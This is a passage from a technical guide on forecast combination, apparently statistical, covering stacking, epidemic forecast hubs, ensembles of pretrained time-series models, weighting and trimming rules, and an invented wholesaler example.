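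Multi-layer stacking combines the forecasts of 14 of these combination methods. It fits the methods on the first four validation windows, uses the fifth to find greedy weights for their forecasts, and then refits the methods on all five. A variant picks the best of the 14 instead of averaging their forecasts.

The table gives errors relative to the error of the median of the base models' forecasts, averaged over the datasets, so a figure below 1 is better than the median. Each probabilistic forecast consists of nine quantiles. The last column comes from a second experiment that left out the five strongest models.

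| Method | Probabilistic forecasts | Datasets on which it was best (probabilistic) | Point forecasts | Probabilistic, six weaker models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median of all models | 1.000 | 3 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Selection of one model | 1.001 | 9 | 1.026 | 1.058 |
| Performance-based average | 0.963 | 3 | 0.989 | 0.994 |
| Greedy ensemble selection | 0.952 | 4 | 0.975 | 0.990 |
| Linear weights | 0.947 | 3 | 0.975 | 0.978 |
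| Nonlinear combination | 1.011 | 4 | 1.033 | 1.002 |
| Selection of one combination | 0.973 | 1 | 0.967 | 0.982 |
| Multi-layer stacking | 0.945 | 20 | 0.954 | 0.947 |

Greedy ensemble selection had about 5% lower error than selecting one model, for both kinds of forecast. Selecting one model was the best method on nine datasets, more than any other method except multi-layer stacking, but its average rank was 5.4 out of 8. So it sometimes found an excellent model but often did badly, which fits Hibon and Evgeniou's account of the risk. Selecting one of the 14 combinations also worked better than selecting one of the 11 models, much as Hibon and Evgeniou found twenty years earlier.

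Selection did worse relative to the median when the strong models were missing. Bosch and colleagues attribute this to the loss of Chronos-Bolt, the strongest single model. A model that is clearly ahead of the others is easy to identify, and averaging it with weaker ones can make the forecast worse. Without it, the remaining models are probably harder to tell apart. The 1.058 doesn't measure how much selection itself got worse, because the median also lost its five best members.

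The main comparison may be slightly unfair to selection, because the table uses five validation windows and selection did best with one. Bosch and colleagues suggest that older data are less informative about accuracy on the test data. Multi-layer stacking was already the best method with two windows, and the nonlinear methods gained the most from additional windows.

Multi-layer stacking usually came first or second on 39 datasets, where most of the combination methods were within 20% of the best one. On the other 11, the methods' results varied more widely and multi-layer stacking tended to do poorly. Bosch and colleagues suspect that one validation window is too little data to fit its top layer.

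Multi-layer stacking's lead over simpler ensembles is also uncertain. With eight methods and 50 datasets, average ranks must differ by about 1.49 to be significantly different under the Nemenyi test. Greedy ensemble selection is 1.51 ranks ahead of selecting one model for probabilistic forecasts and 1.74 ahead for point forecasts. Multi-layer stacking is only 1.11 ranks ahead of the greedy ensemble for probabilistic forecasts and 0.94 ahead for point forecasts. The experiment therefore supports combining models over selecting one more strongly than it supports stacking over a simpler ensemble. Even the greedy ensemble's lead over selection is less certain than the test suggests, because some datasets are closely related, such as the hourly and half-hourly versions of the same taxi data.

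Bosch and colleagues ran everything with a single random seed, so we can't tell how much the results would vary if the neural networks were trained again. The table also shows only the method from each category that ranked best on the test data. This may make the figures a little too good for the linear category, which had 18 methods, and the greedy category, which had three. It doesn't affect selection or multi-layer stacking, because each was the only method in its category.

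### Why learned weights won this time

Bosch and colleagues say their results challenge the forecast combination puzzle, because learned weights clearly beat the median. But the results also fit the usual explanation of the puzzle, which is that weights are estimated with error when the record is short. Many of the methods share weights across all the series in a dataset, so they have a lot of data to learn from. The five validation windows contain 960 forecasts per model in the smallest dataset and about 2.9 million in the largest.

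Elliott and Liao's approximation implies that estimating weights for eleven models adds about 10% to the expected squared error with 100 independent observations, but only 1% with 1,000. The forecasts in these datasets are far from independent, so the true increase is larger than the approximation implies, but it can still be small.

Better weights could also improve accuracy more here than among professional forecasters of US output, who are about equally accurate. The models ranged from seasonal naive to Chronos-Bolt, and the median gives weak and strong models equal weight.

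The nonlinear methods did worse than the median despite all this data, so a combination can still be too flexible for the amount of data used to fit it. The shop has only twelve months of errors for learning weights, so equal weights remain a sensible choice.

### Epidemic forecast hubs

Epidemic forecast hubs test ensembles on forecasts that research teams submit before the outcomes are known. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs FluSight, which collects weekly forecasts of influenza hospital admissions and combines them in an ensemble. *Data-driven forecasting of Flu, RSV, and COVID-19 related outcomes* describes the 2024–25 season, in which teams forecast 23 quantiles at three horizons for 53 areas. Thirty-eight models had enough forecasts for the CDC to evaluate.

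FluSight's ensemble takes the median of the models' forecasts at each quantile. *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health* compares this with other equal-weight ensembles, including the mean of the quantiles and the linear pool, which averages the models' probabilities. The resulting forecasts can differ a lot when the models' forecasts are far apart. If one model forecasts 90 to 110 admissions and another forecasts 190 to 210, averaging their quantiles gives a range of 140 to 160, which is unlikely under either model. The linear pool keeps both ranges and gives each half the probability.

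Single models have beaten the FluSight ensemble. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* ranks the ensemble 8th of 32 in 2023–24 and 20th of 42 in 2024–25 by weighted interval score, which is proportional to the average quantile loss, so lower is better. The paper's own model, Influpaint, came 8th in the second season with a score 19% lower than the ensemble's, but it made its forecasts retrospectively and so did not compete on equal terms. Without it, up to 18 entries were still ahead of the ensemble. The rankings add up the scores over the whole season, so places and weeks with many admissions count the most.

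A health department would have had to know in advance which models those would be. *A prospective real-time transfer learning approach to estimate influenza hospitalizations* lists the CDC's top five models for 2022–23 and 2023–24. The CDC's FluSight ensemble is in both lists. Only two of the other four models from 2022–23 are in the 2023–24 list, and one of those, MIGHTE, is itself an ensemble. The other ranking put the FluSight ensemble 8th in 2023–24, so its place also depends on how the forecasts are scored.

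The ensemble might do better if it gave more weight to models that had recently been accurate. Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, tested this on three FluSight seasons. They gave model $m$ the weight

$$w_m=\frac{e^{-\theta r_m}}{\sum_k e^{-\theta r_k}},$$

where $r_m$ is the model's recent score divided by that of a simple baseline. At $\theta=0$ all the weights are equal. At $\theta=5$, a model with $r=0.8$ gets 2.7 times the weight of a model with $r=1$. Each week, Frutos and colleagues chose the $\theta$ that would have worked best over the previous two, four or six weeks, and limited each model's weight to 30%. They used the weights to compute both a weighted median and a weighted mean.

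The table gives each trained ensemble's score relative to the unweighted median, so figures below 1 are improvements.

| Trained ensemble | US total, 2022–23 | US total, 2023–24 | US total, 2024–25 | States, 2022–23 | States, 2023–24 | States, 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median, 2 weeks | 1.10 | 1.02 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Median, 4 weeks | 0.97 | 1.11 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.03 | 1.01 |
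| Median, 6 weeks | 0.97 | 0.91 | 1.08 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 1.01 |
| Mean, 2 weeks | 2.32 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Mean, 4 weeks | 3.53 | 1.05 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.01 |
| Mean, 6 weeks | 3.59 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 1.04 |

The trained ensembles beat the unweighted median in 23 of the 36 comparisons. In every column at least one of them did better, but a forecaster would have had to pick the right one before the season. The mean with two weeks of training improved on the unweighted median in five of the six columns, but in the sixth its score was more than twice the unweighted median's. The trained medians were never more than 11% worse, probably because a median limits the influence of a single extreme forecast.

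Frutos and colleagues conclude that the unweighted median may still be the best choice until one trained ensemble consistently does better. They also report that in the earlier US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, trained weights worked well for deaths, where the models' accuracy was good and stable, and less well for cases, where it varied from week to week. Flu looks more like COVID-19 cases, because the weights changed considerably during each season. Training on earlier seasons wasn't possible because the set of models changed each year.

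### Ensembles of pretrained models

Pretrained models make it easy to build a large pool, and the best one varies from dataset to dataset. *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?* (2026) compared three families of these models, without fine-tuning, on 30 datasets. A version of Chronos-Bolt was best on 20 datasets and a version of Moirai on the other ten.

An alternative to averaging every available model is to average a selected few. Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *One-Embedding-Fits-All*, combined 13 pretrained models on GIFT-Eval, a public benchmark with 97 forecasting tasks. Their method, ZooCast, picks models without running them on the new task, by comparing the new series with the kinds of series on which each model has done well. It then averages the forecasts of the best-matching models with equal weights. The error in the table is a symmetric percentage error, which divides each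 miss by the average size of the forecast and the outcome.

| Forecast | Error | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 13 models | 0.445 | 5.06 |
| Best single model (Sundial) | 0.430 | 4.85 |
| Average of 3 chosen models | 0.437 | 3.69 |
| Average of 5 chosen models | 0.431 | 3.16 |

The average of all 13 models had a lower error than eleven of its members but a higher error than the best one. Near-copies and weak members hurt an equal-weight average, and this pool has both. It contains several sizes of the same few models, and the three versions of one weak model had errors above 0.51. An average of five chosen models ranked much better than Sundial, though its average error was almost the same. Sundial also had an advantage in this comparison, because Shi and colleagues used the benchmark results to identify it as the best model.

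In *Test-Time Efficient Pretrained Model Portfolios for Time Series Forecasting*, Kayaalp, Türkmen and colleagues (2025) trained small general models from scratch, then built a pool by briefly training copies of each on one kind of data, such as hourly series or energy data. For each new dataset, they compared the model with the lowest validation error to a greedy ensemble. The ensemble was more accurate in 22 of 24 comparisons across different pools, model sizes and error measures, but only by about 1% on average. Kayaalp and colleagues doubt that this gain justifies running several models.

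Averaging these specialists equally instead of using the greedy weights raised the point-forecast error by 0.24, on a scale where the seasonal naive model has an error of 1. This is unsurprising, since equal weights let a specialist in yearly data help forecast an hourly series. Greedy ensembles of models that specialised by frequency had a quantile loss 6% to 8% lower than a single model's, but the reduction was only 1% to 4% for general models that differed only in their random seeds. Kayaalp and colleagues explain that the general models mostly share the same bias, which averaging can't remove.

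A forecaster can also make an ensemble from one model by changing its input. Choudhry, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *A Verifier from the Past*, gave a pretrained model altered versions of the same history, such as only its most recent half, or the changes from one period to the next. They tested each version on past dates, kept up to three that had beaten the unaltered input, and averaged their forecasts with the forecast from the unaltered input. With Chronos-2 on GIFT-Eval, this lowered the MASE by 1.0%, while averaging randomly chosen versions raised it by 4.8%. The method improved results for all twelve combinations of four models and three benchmarks, by 0.5% to 5.9%.

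Choosing the best altered version for each forecast in hindsight would have lowered the quantile loss by 17% to 19%, while the method lowered it by 0.4% to 1.3% on the same tasks. Choudhry and colleagues see this gap as room for better selection, but much of it is probably luck.

In *TW3Cast*, Thierry and Rochet (2026) decided separately for each GIFT-Eval task whether to use one model or an average. They fine-tuned copies of public pretrained models and used only the training data to choose among four options: a single fine-tuned model, an equal-weight average that includes a fine-tuned model, an average of the original models, or a selection contest between the original models and a few others. They chose an average for 54 of the 97 tasks, a single fine-tuned model for 16, and the contest for the remaining 27. The contest could also choose an average when the result was close.

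In September 2026, the complete system had an average rank of 19.4 among 130 leaderboard entries. The best single model in the contest had an average rank of 33.8 when used for every task. Using the contest for every task gave 38.0, so selection alone did worse than one good model. Many leaderboard entries are close together, so the change in rank from 38.0 to 19.4 exaggerates the improvement. On the 70 tasks where the system didn't use the contest, it beat the contest on 69, but typically reduced MASE by only 2%. The comparison also mixes averaging with fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how much averaging contributed. The marketplace firm's rule of averaging three models per customer also did little better than using one good model for everyone.

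*Foundation Models for Demand Forecasting via Dual-Strategy Ensembling* (2025) found that ensembling improved every pretrained model it tested on three sales datasets. This is a weaker result than showing that an ensemble beats the model a forecaster would have selected by validation.

One strong model can also beat an ensemble of weaker ones. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) compared Google's pretrained model TimesFM-3 with classical methods on simulated series. One of these methods was Comb, a standard benchmark that averages simple exponential smoothing methods. TimesFM-3 was more accurate in all 29 comparisons where the difference was significant. These comparisons don't show whether averaging TimesFM-3 with other strong models would have helped.

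The same experiment shows how risky it can be to rely on the wrong single model. In the typical scenario, three of the other four pretrained models were within 2% to 4% of the best method. In its worst scenario, each of the four had an error 2.2 to 3.1 times the best method's.

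## Deciding whether to ensemble, and building the ensemble

A forecaster who has validated several models already has most of the data needed to decide whether to average them. The decision can follow these steps:

1. Put every model's errors, including the benchmark's, in one table, for the same origins and at the horizon of use.
2. Leave out each origin in turn and see whether a different model then has the lowest error. With many origins, redraw them at random instead.
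3. Compare the models' root mean squared errors (RMSEs) and the correlations between their errors.
4. Ask whether someone has to explain each forecast, who will maintain the models, and how long they take to run.
5. Choose one model, all of them or a subset, and start with equal weights.
6. Compare the result with the benchmark and the selected model on untouched data.

For step 3, suppose the current forecast is an equal-weight average of $m$ models, or a single model if $m=1$. Let $x$ be a new model's RMSE divided by the current forecast's, and $\rho$ the correlation between their errors. If both are unbiased, adding the new model with equal weight lowers the expected squared error when

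$$x^2+2m\rho x<2m+1.$$

The table gives the largest $x$ that passes.

| Error correlation | Added to 1 model | Added to an average of 3 | Added to an average of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.30 | 1.54 | 1.76 |
| 0.8 | 1.11 | 1.17 | 1.22 |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 1.08 | 1.10 |

A large pool can include a weaker new model because each member has little weight. An exact copy of a member always fails the test if the existing members are equally accurate and equally correlated. With few forecast origins, both $x$ and $\rho$ are rough estimates, so narrowly passing or failing is weak evidence.

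| What the forecaster finds | Choice |
|---|---|
| The same model wins whichever origin is left out, and the others fail the inequality | One model |
| The models make almost the same errors | The one that is cheapest to run or easiest to explain |
| The lead keeps changing, and the models are similar in accuracy but make different errors | All models |
| Several good models come with poor ones or near-copies | A subset |
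| The record is too short to tell good models from poor ones | All models, or their median |
| Someone must explain every forecast, or computing time is tight | One model, unless the measured gain is worth the cost |

Stability can be a reason to ensemble, apart from any gain in accuracy. Kourentzes, Barrow and Petropoulos (2018), in *Another look at forecast selection and combination*, point out that switching models too often disrupts planning and makes users trust the forecasts less. Averaging several models' forecasts usually causes less abrupt changes than switching from one model to another.

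### Which models to include

Including every candidate in the ensemble avoids judging them on noisy data. It also keeps models that look weak now but may do well if conditions change. But equal weights give a bad model as much influence as a good one.

Kourentzes and colleagues treat selection and full combination as the two ends of a range, with pools of different sizes in between. Their rule, called forecast islands, adds models from best to worst until the error jumps. At each step it computes the lower and upper quartiles, $Q_1$ and $Q_3$, of the gaps between neighbouring models' errors, from a zero for the best model up to the newest gap. It stops if the newest gap is at least

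$$T=Q_3+1.5\,(Q_3-Q_1).$$

Suppose seven models have errors of 7.5, 7.6, 7.8, 7.9, 8.1, 9.6 and 9.7. The sixth model's error is 1.5 higher than the fifth's, which exceeds the threshold of 0.35, so the pool consists of the first five models.

They tested the rule on 2,426 series with 30 versions of exponential smoothing. The table gives mean absolute errors relative to those of the model AICc selected, so lower is better. The averages weight each model by the inverse of its squared error in validation, except in the equal-weight row.

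| Forecast | All series | M3 monthly | US inventories | UK manufacturer | US supermarket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with the lowest validation error | 1.006 | 0.991 | 1.016 | 1.009 | 1.019 |
| All 30, equal weights | 1.040 | 1.033 | 1.077 | 1.019 | 1.041 |
| All 30, inverse-error weights | 0.991 | 0.955 | 1.020 | 1.002 | 1.021 |
| Best quarter of the models | 0.983 | 0.966 | 0.991 | 1.002 | 0.994 |
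| Forecast islands | 0.987 | 0.967 | 0.994 | 0.998 | 1.005 |

In every data set, averaging all 30 models equally did worse than selecting one, probably because many of the models had a trend or seasonal pattern that didn't suit the series. The island pools beat selection in every data set, but by only about 2% overall. They did slightly worse than keeping the best quarter of the models, but that method requires the forecaster to choose the cut-off.

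Weighting models can have much the same effect as trimming the pool. When Kourentzes and colleagues used weights proportional to $e^{-\Delta_i/2}$, where $\Delta_i$ is how far a model's AICc is above the lowest, the combination of all 30 models had a relative error of 0.987, and the smaller pools had errors of 0.986 or 0.987. A model whose AICc is 10 points above the lowest gets less than 1% of the best model's weight, so it is practically excluded already.

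A poor model can still improve an average if its errors differ enough from the others'. Wang, Kang and Li (2022), in *Another look at forecast trimming for combinations*, build this trade-off into a trimming rule. For an equal-weight average of $M$ forecasts,

$$\text{MSE of the average}=\frac1M\sum_{i}\text{MSE}_i-\frac1{M^2}\sum_{i<j}D_{ij},$$

where $D_{ij}$ is the mean squared difference between forecasts $i$ and $j$. The rule discards models whose absolute errors vary unusually much. It then repeatedly removes the model whose departure gives the lowest error for the average, until a removal would cut that error by less than 5% or only two models remain.

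On 103,826 series from three M-competitions, trimming forecasts for both accuracy and diversity lowered the average MASE from 1.570 to 1.518. Trimming for accuracy alone gave 1.519, so considering diversity added almost nothing. Trimming for diversity alone gave 1.749, because the most unusual forecasts are often the worst. However, nearly all the series came from the M4 competition, and on the M3 series trimming for both raised the MASE from 1.387 to 1.399.

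Duplicates need a separate check, because two near-copies of a good model both pass an accuracy screen. In their review of forecast combinations, Wang and colleagues describe a method by Lichtendahl and Winkler that removes models less accurate than a simple benchmark, then screens out pairs with highly correlated errors. From each pair, the forecaster can keep whichever model is more accurate or needs less computing time.

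A forecaster can also use a model confidence set to choose the ensemble's members. In *Opening the Black Box*, Attolico (2025) forecast Singapore's quarterly economic growth with nine machine-learning models over 26 quarters from 2017 to 2023. A set at the 10% level kept six models and dropped two tree-based models and a neural network. Attolico averaged the six with equal weights, with inverse-error weights, and with exponential weights that react quickly to recent errors. The table gives RMSEs relative to a random-walk forecast.

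| Forecast | All 26 quarters | Without 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Elastic net (a regression that shrinks its coefficients) | 0.247 | 0.394 |
| Gated recurrent unit (a neural network) | 0.445 | 0.342 |
| Equal weights | 0.247 | 0.387 |
| Inverse-error weights | 0.229 | 0.393 |
| Exponential weights | 0.195 | 0.370 |

The equal-weight average only tied with the best single model over the whole period, and without 2020 the neural network beat all three averages. The lead of the average with exponential weights comes largely from 2020 and may not be real. Two models had 83% of the weight in the first quarter of that year and almost none in the second, when the pandemic hit. If Attolico used the second-quarter weights to forecast that same quarter, the forecast already used the outcome. The study also appears to have chosen the six models and scored their averages on the same 26 quarters, which favours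 the averages.

With a short record, a confidence set may keep nearly everything, and it does nothing about duplicates.

### Choosing the weights

The mean can be computed without past errors, but one extreme forecast can shift it a lot. The mean of 98, 103, 105, 109 and 185 is 120, while the median is 105. A trimmed mean drops the same share of forecasts at each end, and dropping one at each end here gives 105.7. Weiss, Raviv and Roetzer (2018), in *Forecast Combinations in R using the ForecastComb Package*, also describe the winsorized mean, which replaces the extremes with their nearest remaining values and gives 105.8. Wang and colleagues report no consensus on whether the mean or the median is more accurate, so the main reason to use a median or a trimmed mean is that the pool sometimes produces extreme forecasts.

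Inverse-error weights need enough past forecasts to estimate each model's accuracy:

$$w_i=\frac{\text{MSE}_i^{-k}}{\sum_j\text{MSE}_j^{-k}}.$$

With $k=0$ the weights are equal, and a larger $k$ shifts weight towards the best models. For the earlier models with RMSEs of 10 and 12, raising $k$ from 1 to 2 increases the better model's weight from 0.59 to 0.67. Inverse-rank weights use each model's rank instead of its error, so one very large error changes them less. But with four models, the top-ranked model gets 48% of the weight and the second gets 24%, even if the two are almost tied.

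AFTER updates the weights after each outcome:

$$w_{i,t+1}=\frac{w_{i,t}\,\hat\sigma_{i,t}^{-1}\exp\!\left(-e_{i,t}^2/2\hat\sigma_{i,t}^2\right)}{\sum_j w_{j,t}\,\hat\sigma_{j,t}^{-1}\exp\!\left(-e_{j,t}^2/2\hat\sigma_{j,t}^2\right)},$$

where $\hat\sigma_{i,t}$ is the standard deviation of model $i$'s errors, estimated before the outcome. If two models start with equal weights and both have $\hat\sigma=10$, a month with errors of 5 and 15 changes the weights to 73% and 27%. Zou and Yang found in *Combining time series models for forecasting* (2004) that AFTER forecast more accurately than selection in several settings. It reacts quickly, which helps when one model really is better and hurts when the month was a fluke.

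Greedy selection builds an ensemble by repeatedly adding the model that most reduces the ensemble's error. It needs enough data to compare whole ensembles. Allowing only a few additions keeps the weights coarse and makes the ensemble less able to fit noise.

Stacking fits a model that predicts the outcome from the forecasts. Its simplest version is a regression, which chooses the weights that minimise

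$$\sum_t\Big(y_t-\sum_i w_i\hat y_{i,t}\Big)^2\quad\text{with}\quad w_i\ge0,\ \sum_i w_i=1.$$

Weiss and colleagues warn that without these restrictions, small changes in the data can cause large changes in the weights, because forecasts of the same outcome are usually highly correlated. The restrictions often improve accuracy in practice, although they rule out some combinations that would be better in theory. An unrestricted regression with a constant can also correct bias. More flexible versions of stacking need far more data, usually from many series at once.

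All these weights have to come from held-out forecasts. In the shop's example, weights proportional to the inverse of the mean absolute error would give the regression 57% on the fitting data but only 36% on the validation data. The fitting data give the overfitted model too much weight because it was fitted to those outcomes. For a fair test of the weights, the forecaster should set them at each origin using only errors known by then. For three-month-ahead forecasts made at the end of October, the latest usable error comes from the forecast made at the end of July.

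### Averaging probabilities or quantiles

Probabilistic forecasts can be averaged in two ways. Suppose two models forecast January's sales as normal distributions with means of 100 and 120 units, both with a standard deviation of 10. Averaging probabilities means that the chance of selling at most $y$ units is the average of the two models' chances. The result has mean $\tilde\mu=110$ and variance

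$$\tilde\sigma^2=\tfrac12(\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2)+\tfrac12\big[(\mu_1-\tilde\mu)^2+(\mu_2-\tilde\mu)^2\big]=100+100=200,$$

so its standard deviation is 14.1. Averaging quantiles means taking the midpoint of the two 10% quantiles, the midpoint of the two 90% quantiles, and so on. For these two models the result is a normal distribution with mean 110 and standard deviation 10.

| Method | 10% quantile | 90% quantile |
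|---|---|---|
| Averaging probabilities | 91.5 | 128.5 |
| Averaging quantiles | 97.2 | 122.8 |

Averaging probabilities treats disagreement between the models as extra uncertainty. Whether that helps depends on how accurate the models' uncertainty estimates are. Suppose two models each give a forecast with a standard deviation of 10, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. If 10 is correct, the error of their average has a standard deviation of 8.7. Averaging quantiles gives 10, which is slightly too wide, and averaging probabilities typically gives 11.2. If the models are overconfident and their errors have a standard deviation of 15, the error of the average has a standard deviation of 13.0. Averaging quantiles still gives 10, but averaging probabilities gives about 12.5.

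Wang and colleagues cite two comparisons, by Lichtendahl and colleagues and by Busetti, that favoured averaging quantiles overall. Averaging quantiles is a reasonable default, but a forecaster whose 80% intervals contain far fewer than 80% of past outcomes should also try averaging probabilities.

### What an ensemble costs to run

*The cost of ensembling* measured accuracy and computing time on two retail sales datasets, the daily M5 data and weekly data from the VN1 contest. It averaged the two to five most accurate models on each dataset, and separately the two to five fastest. The quantile loss in the table is averaged over 14 quantiles and scaled.

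| Data | Forecast | RMSSE | Quantile loss | Computing time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M5 | XGBoost alone | 0.739 | 0.246 | 4.3 |
| M5 | Two most accurate models | 0.741 | 0.244 | 16.6 |
| M5 | Four most accurate models | 0.743 | 0.241 | 25.7 |
| M5 | Four fastest models | 0.751 | 0.242 | 15.2 |
| VN1 | Simple neural network alone | 1.554 | 0.806 | 0.3 |
| VN1 | Two most accurate models | 1.478 | 0.826 | 0.6 |
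| VN1 | Four most accurate models | 1.530 | 0.926 | 7.9 |

On M5, XGBoost alone had the best point forecasts and took about a quarter as long as the two-model ensemble. An ensemble of the four most accurate models lowered the quantile loss by 2% but took six times as long. On VN1, averaging two models reduced the RMSSE by 5% and added about twenty minutes of computing, but made the quantile forecasts slightly worse. Adding a third and a fourth model raised both errors, and the fourth, a random forest, accounted for most of the computing time.

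The study chose the "most accurate" models by their errors on the test period, so the ensembles and the best single models both look better than they would have if the models had been chosen in advance. Its VN1 figures for the fastest models also seem to contain a mistake. The average of the two fastest has a quantile loss of 4.39, higher than any single model's, but averaging two models' quantiles can't give a higher loss than the worse of the two on the same data.

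For a retailer with 200,000 products and 5,000 stores, the study estimates that an ensemble retrained weekly on the M5 pattern would cost about $2.25 million in cloud computing, over three times as much as a single model. Not retraining it during the test year would cut the cost to about $500,000. Without retraining, the ensembles' RMSSE rose by less than 2% on M5 and less than 3% on VN1. Quantile forecasts on M5 worsened more, and both data sets were fairly stable, so a business whose sales patterns change quickly should retrain more often. Retraining less often may save more than dropping a model from the ensemble, but a forecaster should compare both options in validation.

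### A worked case

The wholesaler wants to forecast next month's sales of a product group, measured in pallets. It has four models and forecasts from eight monthly origins. The numbers are invented, and each error is the outcome minus the forecast.

| Origin | Seasonal naive | Smoothing | ARIMA | LightGBM | Average of all four | Average of smoothing and LightGBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +15 | +8 | +9 | −3 | +7.25 | +2.5 |
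| 2 | −12 | −5 | −4 | −9 | −7.5 | −7 |
| 3 | +4 | +6 | +7 | +9 | +6.5 | +7.5 |
| 4 | −14 | −9 | −10 | −4 | −9.25 | −6.5 |
| 5 | +16 | +4 | +3 | +10 | +8.25 | +7 |
| 6 | +9 | +10 | +11 | +3 | +8.25 | +6.5 |
| 7 | −3 | −7 | −6 | +5 | −2.75 | −1 |
| 8 | −13 | −3 | −5 | −9 | −7.5 | −6 |
| RMSE | 11.7 | 6.9 | 7.4 | 7.1 | 7.4 | 5.9 |

Smoothing has the lowest error of the four models, but its lead depends on which origins are included. Leaving out one origin at a time makes LightGBM the best model in four of the eight cases. A test of equal squared error between smoothing and LightGBM gives p = 0.91.

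The errors of smoothing and LightGBM have a correlation of 0.44, and the two models' RMSEs differ by 3%, so adding LightGBM to smoothing easily satisfies the inequality. The errors of smoothing and ARIMA have a correlation of 0.99. Adding ARIMA to the pair does not satisfy the inequality and would raise the RMSE from 5.9 to 6.2. Seasonal naive fails by a wide margin, and the average of all four models is worse than smoothing alone.

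Forecast islands would also drop seasonal naive. The models' mean squared errors are 47.5, 50.3, 54.6 and 137, and the gap between the last two exceeds the threshold of 57. It would keep ARIMA because ARIMA performs well on its own, so the wholesaler still needs the check for duplicates. Greedy selection picks smoothing and then LightGBM, and adding any third model raises the error.

More elaborate weights would add little here. Weighting by inverse squared error gives smoothing 51% and LightGBM 49%. The estimated optimal weights for smoothing, ARIMA and LightGBM are 2.40, −1.85 and 0.45. The combined forecast has an RMSE of 5.5, but on the same eight months used to estimate the weights. Without the last origin, the weights become 1.60, −1.11 and 0.51. Weights that change this much after losing one month are mostly noise, so the wholesaler averages smoothing and LightGBM equally.

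The average isn't significantly better than smoothing either (p = 0.43). The wholesaler chooses it because it has the lower estimated error, LightGBM is cheap to run, and nobody needs a forecast from a single explainable model. If LightGBM needed a specialist to maintain it, the wholesaler would have to compare the specialist's salary with the cost of the stock errors the average avoids.

The RMSE of 5.9 is probably too low, because the wholesaler compared several ensembles on these eight months. The wholesaler therefore fixes the members and weights and forecasts twelve later months it has not used. Suppose the RMSE on those months is 11.3 for seasonal naive, 7.4 for smoothing and 6.7 for the average. The average's advantage over smoothing has shrunk from 14% to 9%, but the average still has the lowest error, so the wholesaler puts it into use.

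If smoothing had done better in the test, the wholesaler could have chosen again using all twenty months, but it would then have needed new months to test whichever forecast it chose.

Once the ensemble is in use, the wholesaler keeps recording the errors of seasonal naive, smoothing, LightGBM and the average. A run of errors with the same sign suggests a bias that averaging can't remove, and a rising correlation between the two members' errors means that the second model adds less. The wholesaler also decides in advance what to issue if LightGBM fails to run, in this case smoothing alone. It reviews the ensemble's membership once a year, when it has twelve new errors. If it wants to test every month whether the average is still better, it needs a sequential method.
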